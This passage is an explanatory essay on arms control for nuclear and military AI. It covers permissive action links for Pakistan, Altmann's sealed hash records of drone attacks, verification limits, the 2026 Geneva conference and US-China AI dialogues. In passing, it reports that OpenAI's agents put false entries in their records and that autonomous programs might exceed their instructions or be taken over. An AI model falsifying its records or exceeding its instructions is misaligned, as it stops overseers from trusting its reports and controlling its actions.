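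Pakistan was a more urgent case. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American officials worried that extremists, or officers who sympathized with them, might get hold of a Pakistani nuclear weapon. Sanger and Broad reported in the New York Times in November 2007 that the United States had secretly spent almost $100 million over six years to help Pakistan secure its arsenal. The money bought equipment such as helicopters, night-vision goggles and nuclear detectors, but not PALs, because the Bush administration decided after a debate that the law did not allow it to share them.

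Pakistan has never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars the United States from helping countries outside the five recognized nuclear powers to make nuclear weapons. A lawyer could plausibly argue that a lock built into a bomb is part of the bomb. Harold Agnew, who had first suggested the locks, disagreed with the policy and told the Times that the most important thing was to prevent unauthorized use, whichever country owned the weapon. Pakistani officials have since said that they developed their own code locks, but outsiders can't check this.

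### Why such help is hard to give and to accept

Pakistani officials suspected that any American device inside a warhead might contain a hidden switch that would let Washington disable the weapon. The suspicion was reasonable, because a permissive action link (PAL) is designed to be able to stop a weapon from working, and Pakistan would have to trust a foreign supplier about who else could operate it. A Pakistani general would have had in mind stories like that of the doctored equipment that reportedly reached the Soviet pipeline.

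In November 2007 Tim Dierks, a member of a cryptography mailing list, suggested a way around this problem. If engineers published an open-source PAL, any nuclear state could inspect the design and build its own copy without trusting the United States. Bellovin (2007) replied in *Open-source PAL* that he did not think it would be fruitful. He wrote that a circuit that keeps a bomb from arming is easy to make, but "the hard part is doing so with high assurance against attacks," which depends heavily on the particular weapon's design.

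His answer also explains the giver's reluctance. If a good lock has to fit one particular bomb, useful advice requires discussing how that bomb works. The American expert might learn Pakistan's design, and his questions might reveal something about American ones. Publishing a design avoids this exchange but, by Bellovin's reasoning, leaves out the most valuable part. Ding similarly argues that a description can be enough to share a simple safeguard, but a complicated one requires experts to work together closely, which governments allow only when they have some trust in each other.

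Better control might also encourage a country to take more risks with its weapons. Pakistan reportedly kept its warheads apart from its missiles at the time, which is a crude but effective safeguard. With good locks, it might have felt safe assembling the weapons and moving them toward the Indian border, just as the US Army became more willing to put nuclear artillery near the front in Germany. The help could then have increased the danger it was meant to reduce. But withholding the locks didn't stop Pakistan from developing weapons for the battlefield, and in 2011 it tested a short-range missile designed to carry a nuclear warhead. The case for helping is strongest when a country is going to deploy its weapons anyway.

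### What changes with AI

RAND warns that the United States could make Chinese AI more capable by helping to make it safer. This risk is greater than it was with nuclear weapons, because a PAL does not make a bomb more powerful, but a method that makes an AI model follow instructions reliably also makes the model more useful in a weapon. RAND therefore considers it safer to avoid technical matters and cooperate on topics such as risk management and incident reporting.

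Some software safeguards are easier to share than a PAL. The seL4 kernel, which kept the hacked camera software contained on DARPA's helicopter, is open source, and anyone can run its proofs on their own computer. A foreign air force that used it would not have to take an American supplier's word that the kernel had no hidden switch. Bellovin's objection still applies to the remaining work, because the air force's own engineers would have to decide which programs on their drone could communicate, and a mistake there would undo much of the protection.

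Another obstacle, which barely arises with nuclear locks, is that armies at war want to capture or misdirect enemy drones, as Ukrainian special forces say they did with a Russian one. A state that helped its rival build unhackable drones would lose that option. It would probably be more willing to help secure the systems that warn of nuclear attack, where a takeover by a third party or a misaligned AI could kill its own citizens.

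Even modest cooperation needs people who know one another. RAND concludes from the history of PALs that early contact between experts can be critical to later cooperation. The United States and China opened a nuclear security center outside Beijing about ten years ago, but rivalry has since "derailed official engagement," according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026). Experts from both countries still met there unofficially in July 2026.

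### A sealed record of each attack

A state that has put good controls on its weapons may want to prove it, and its rivals will want proof. This is very difficult because the controls depend on software. The same drone can attack under remote control or by itself, and Gubrud and Altmann (2013) wrote in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* that changing from one to the other could be as simple as "throwing a (software) switch." No armed force is likely to let foreigners read its weapons' code. Even if one did, it could load a different version as soon as the inspectors left (Altmann, 2024, *Verification Is Possible*). A dormant autonomous mode also endangers the weapon's owner, because a hacker or the weapon's own software might turn it on.

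Gubrud and Altmann proposed checking each attack afterward instead. They had in mind a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons, with exceptions for some last-second defenses, and require a person to choose every other target. The check would work like this:

1. The operator's console records the video and data he saw, the commands he gave, a view of his hands on the controls, and codes identifying him and his commander.
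2. When he orders the attack, a device computes a hash of that record. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the original, and nobody can work backward from it to the contents. The device stores the hash with the time.
3. The console sends the hash and the time to a second device on the weapon, which has separately logged the moment of firing.
4. Inspectors from an international organization periodically collect the hashes. The state keeps the records themselves.
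5. If an attack looks suspicious, the inspectors ask for its record, compute the hash again and compare it with the one they hold.

Gubrud and Altmann call the devices "glass boxes" because their hardware and software would be open to anyone. Like the trusted core of a weapon's safeguards, the devices are small enough to inspect thoroughly. The weapon's own software stays secret, and the hashes would be useless to a spy. Altmann suggests that states hand over the full records months later, when the records no longer matter to the fighting.

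| Question | What the sealed record shows |
|---|---|
| Did anyone change the record after the attack? | A matching hash is very strong evidence that nobody did |
| Did a command from the console come before the shot? | Yes, if both devices worked and their clocks agreed |
| Did a person assess the target? | Only what was on his screen and what his hands did |
| Was the record true when the device sealed it? | Not by itself |
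| Can the weapon attack without a person? | No evidence either way |

The first of these assurances is the strongest. With a hash of 256 bits, a common length, the chance that an altered record would match by accident is about 1 in 10^77. But the seal protects false records as well as true ones, and Gubrud and Altmann acknowledge that it is hard to prove a particular person gave a command. They propose combining several kinds of evidence to make forgery difficult. Altmann wrote in 2024 that researchers still needed to study the possibility of cheating systematically.

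Records that a person operated the controls are also weak evidence of judgment, because an operator who approved every target the software suggested would still produce flawless records. Gubrud and Altmann anticipated this problem. Their treaty would require commanders to hold fire unless they had enough information to distinguish fighters from civilians without relying on a machine's assessment. The recorded video would go further than most existing rules by letting inspectors judge whether the operator could have seen what he was shooting at, but it would not show whether he looked.

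Altmann would have inspectors choose some attacks to check at random and others because of warning signs, such as reactions too fast for a person or more groups of drones operating at once than the known operators could control. Random checks work well against frequent violations. If 1 attack in 100 broke the rule and the records showed it, a random sample of 100 records would have about a 63 percent chance of including a violation, and a sample of 300 about a 95 percent chance. A state that used its weapons' autonomous mode only once, on the first day of a major war, would probably escape a random check. Checking records would also miss violations by weapons the state had never registered.

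The scheme could help an owner investigate its own weapons. If the device on a drone logged a shot and the console had issued no earlier command, the owner would have good reason to suspect a malfunction or takeover. OpenAI's agents put false entries in their records in July 2026. A seal held outside the weapon's software would at least expose later changes to the records. Missing data would not prove a malfunction or takeover, since jamming can interrupt the link between console and weapon.

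Altmann argues that the technology is cheap and that the main problem is political will, because armed forces already record remote-controlled attacks. He is probably right about the cost, but nobody appears to have tested the complete system in the field. In 2024 he also thought a preventive ban was still possible because, apart from some early models, weapons that search an area for targets did not yet exist. Such a ban is becoming harder to achieve, because a Swedish drone has since selected and struck a target on its own, and armed forces would now have to give up something they have begun to use.

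### Verifying claims about military AI

Civilian AI developers also face the problem of proving claims about their systems without giving the systems away. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), Brundage, Avin and colleagues asked how developers could make claims precise enough for others to check. They recommended measures including outside audits, shared incident reports, records of how safety-critical systems were built and used, and secure hardware. These proposals were mainly for civilian companies. A regulator can force a company to admit an auditor, but nobody can force a nuclear power to do so, and an auditor who found a weakness in a missile would know a military secret.

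Nuclear inspectors have often avoided this difficulty by measuring something physical. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives an example from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, though the two looked alike from the outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads emitted, with little disruption to the missile bases.

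No such measurement exists for neural networks. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, write that research into networks' inner workings is not yet mature enough to provide conclusive evidence that all experts would accept. A rival's experts would be even harder to convince, because they have reasons to doubt the evidence. Fujimoto and Benz add that private companies are driving AI's development and that the technology changes faster than diplomats can negotiate. They think it may be too early for AI arms control and see more immediate promise in confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make each side's behavior easier for the other to understand.

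Altmann's records could serve this purpose without a treaty if both sides trusted an intermediary to hold the hashes. A state accused of letting a machine attack civilians could then release its recording and show that nobody had edited it since the intermediary received its hash. States with nothing to hide would benefit most, so a refusal to take part would be weak evidence that a state had something to hide.

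### The UN conference of November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a few opponents can block the rest. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons hoped that the review conference in Geneva in November 2026 would authorize negotiations. Halfway through the conference, 98 states backed binding rules, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

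Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reports that the convention's 128 parties could not agree at the conference on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition. Supporters of a ban could negotiate elsewhere, as other governments did when they banned antipersonnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. But the United States and Russia did not join those treaties. If they also stayed out of a ban on autonomous weapons, it would not cover two of the countries whose weapons most worry its supporters.

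Voluntary commitments have also had trouble attracting the biggest powers. At a February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, the United States and China declined to join a declaration on the responsible military use of AI, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The two countries have made more progress with each other. They agreed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. At their May 2026 summit in Beijing, they agreed to start a government dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). Trump and Xi met again at the White House in September. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) reports that the American summary announced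 a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and a channel for communicating about incidents. The next exchange was due by November, but neither government appears to have published an account of one.

Lonergan points out that these agreements lack verification and enforcement and would not restrain either country's AI. She judges them as confidence-building measures, which is fair. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that agreements on AI in nuclear systems may be easier to reach than other agreements on AI or on nuclear weapons. The alternatives are certainly doing badly, as New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 with no successor.

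*Advancing human control of military AI*, published through the Brookings Institution that September, presents more specific proposals from two authors, one from each country. Baptista and Chen (2026) summarize them in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Melanie Sisson of Brookings would let only humans start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or other strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University would forbid AI to decide on nuclear use or to attack nuclear command systems by itself, and would also protect energy, finance and healthcare. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

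Sisson's concern is close to the problem of rogue software. An autonomous program might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the country it attacked could not easily tell whether its rival had ordered the attack. Jiang proposes a military hotline for such incidents, so one government could quickly tell the other that an operation was accidental, unauthorized or still under investigation.

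A hotline helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, Chinese officials refused to take American calls about a suspected Chinese spy balloon. Baptista and Chen quote Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, who says that China's leaders may take days or longer to settle on a response before anyone wants to talk. An AI incident might leave only minutes to respond. The other side also has to believe the caller, and it might not, because a government that had ordered the attack would have good reason to call it an accident.

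Jiang also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control," because the two countries could use the same words to justify very different degrees of machine autonomy. Experts in the unofficial dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University had already run into this problem. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) explains that the American and Chinese teams each wrote their own glossary so that each could understand exactly what the other meant.
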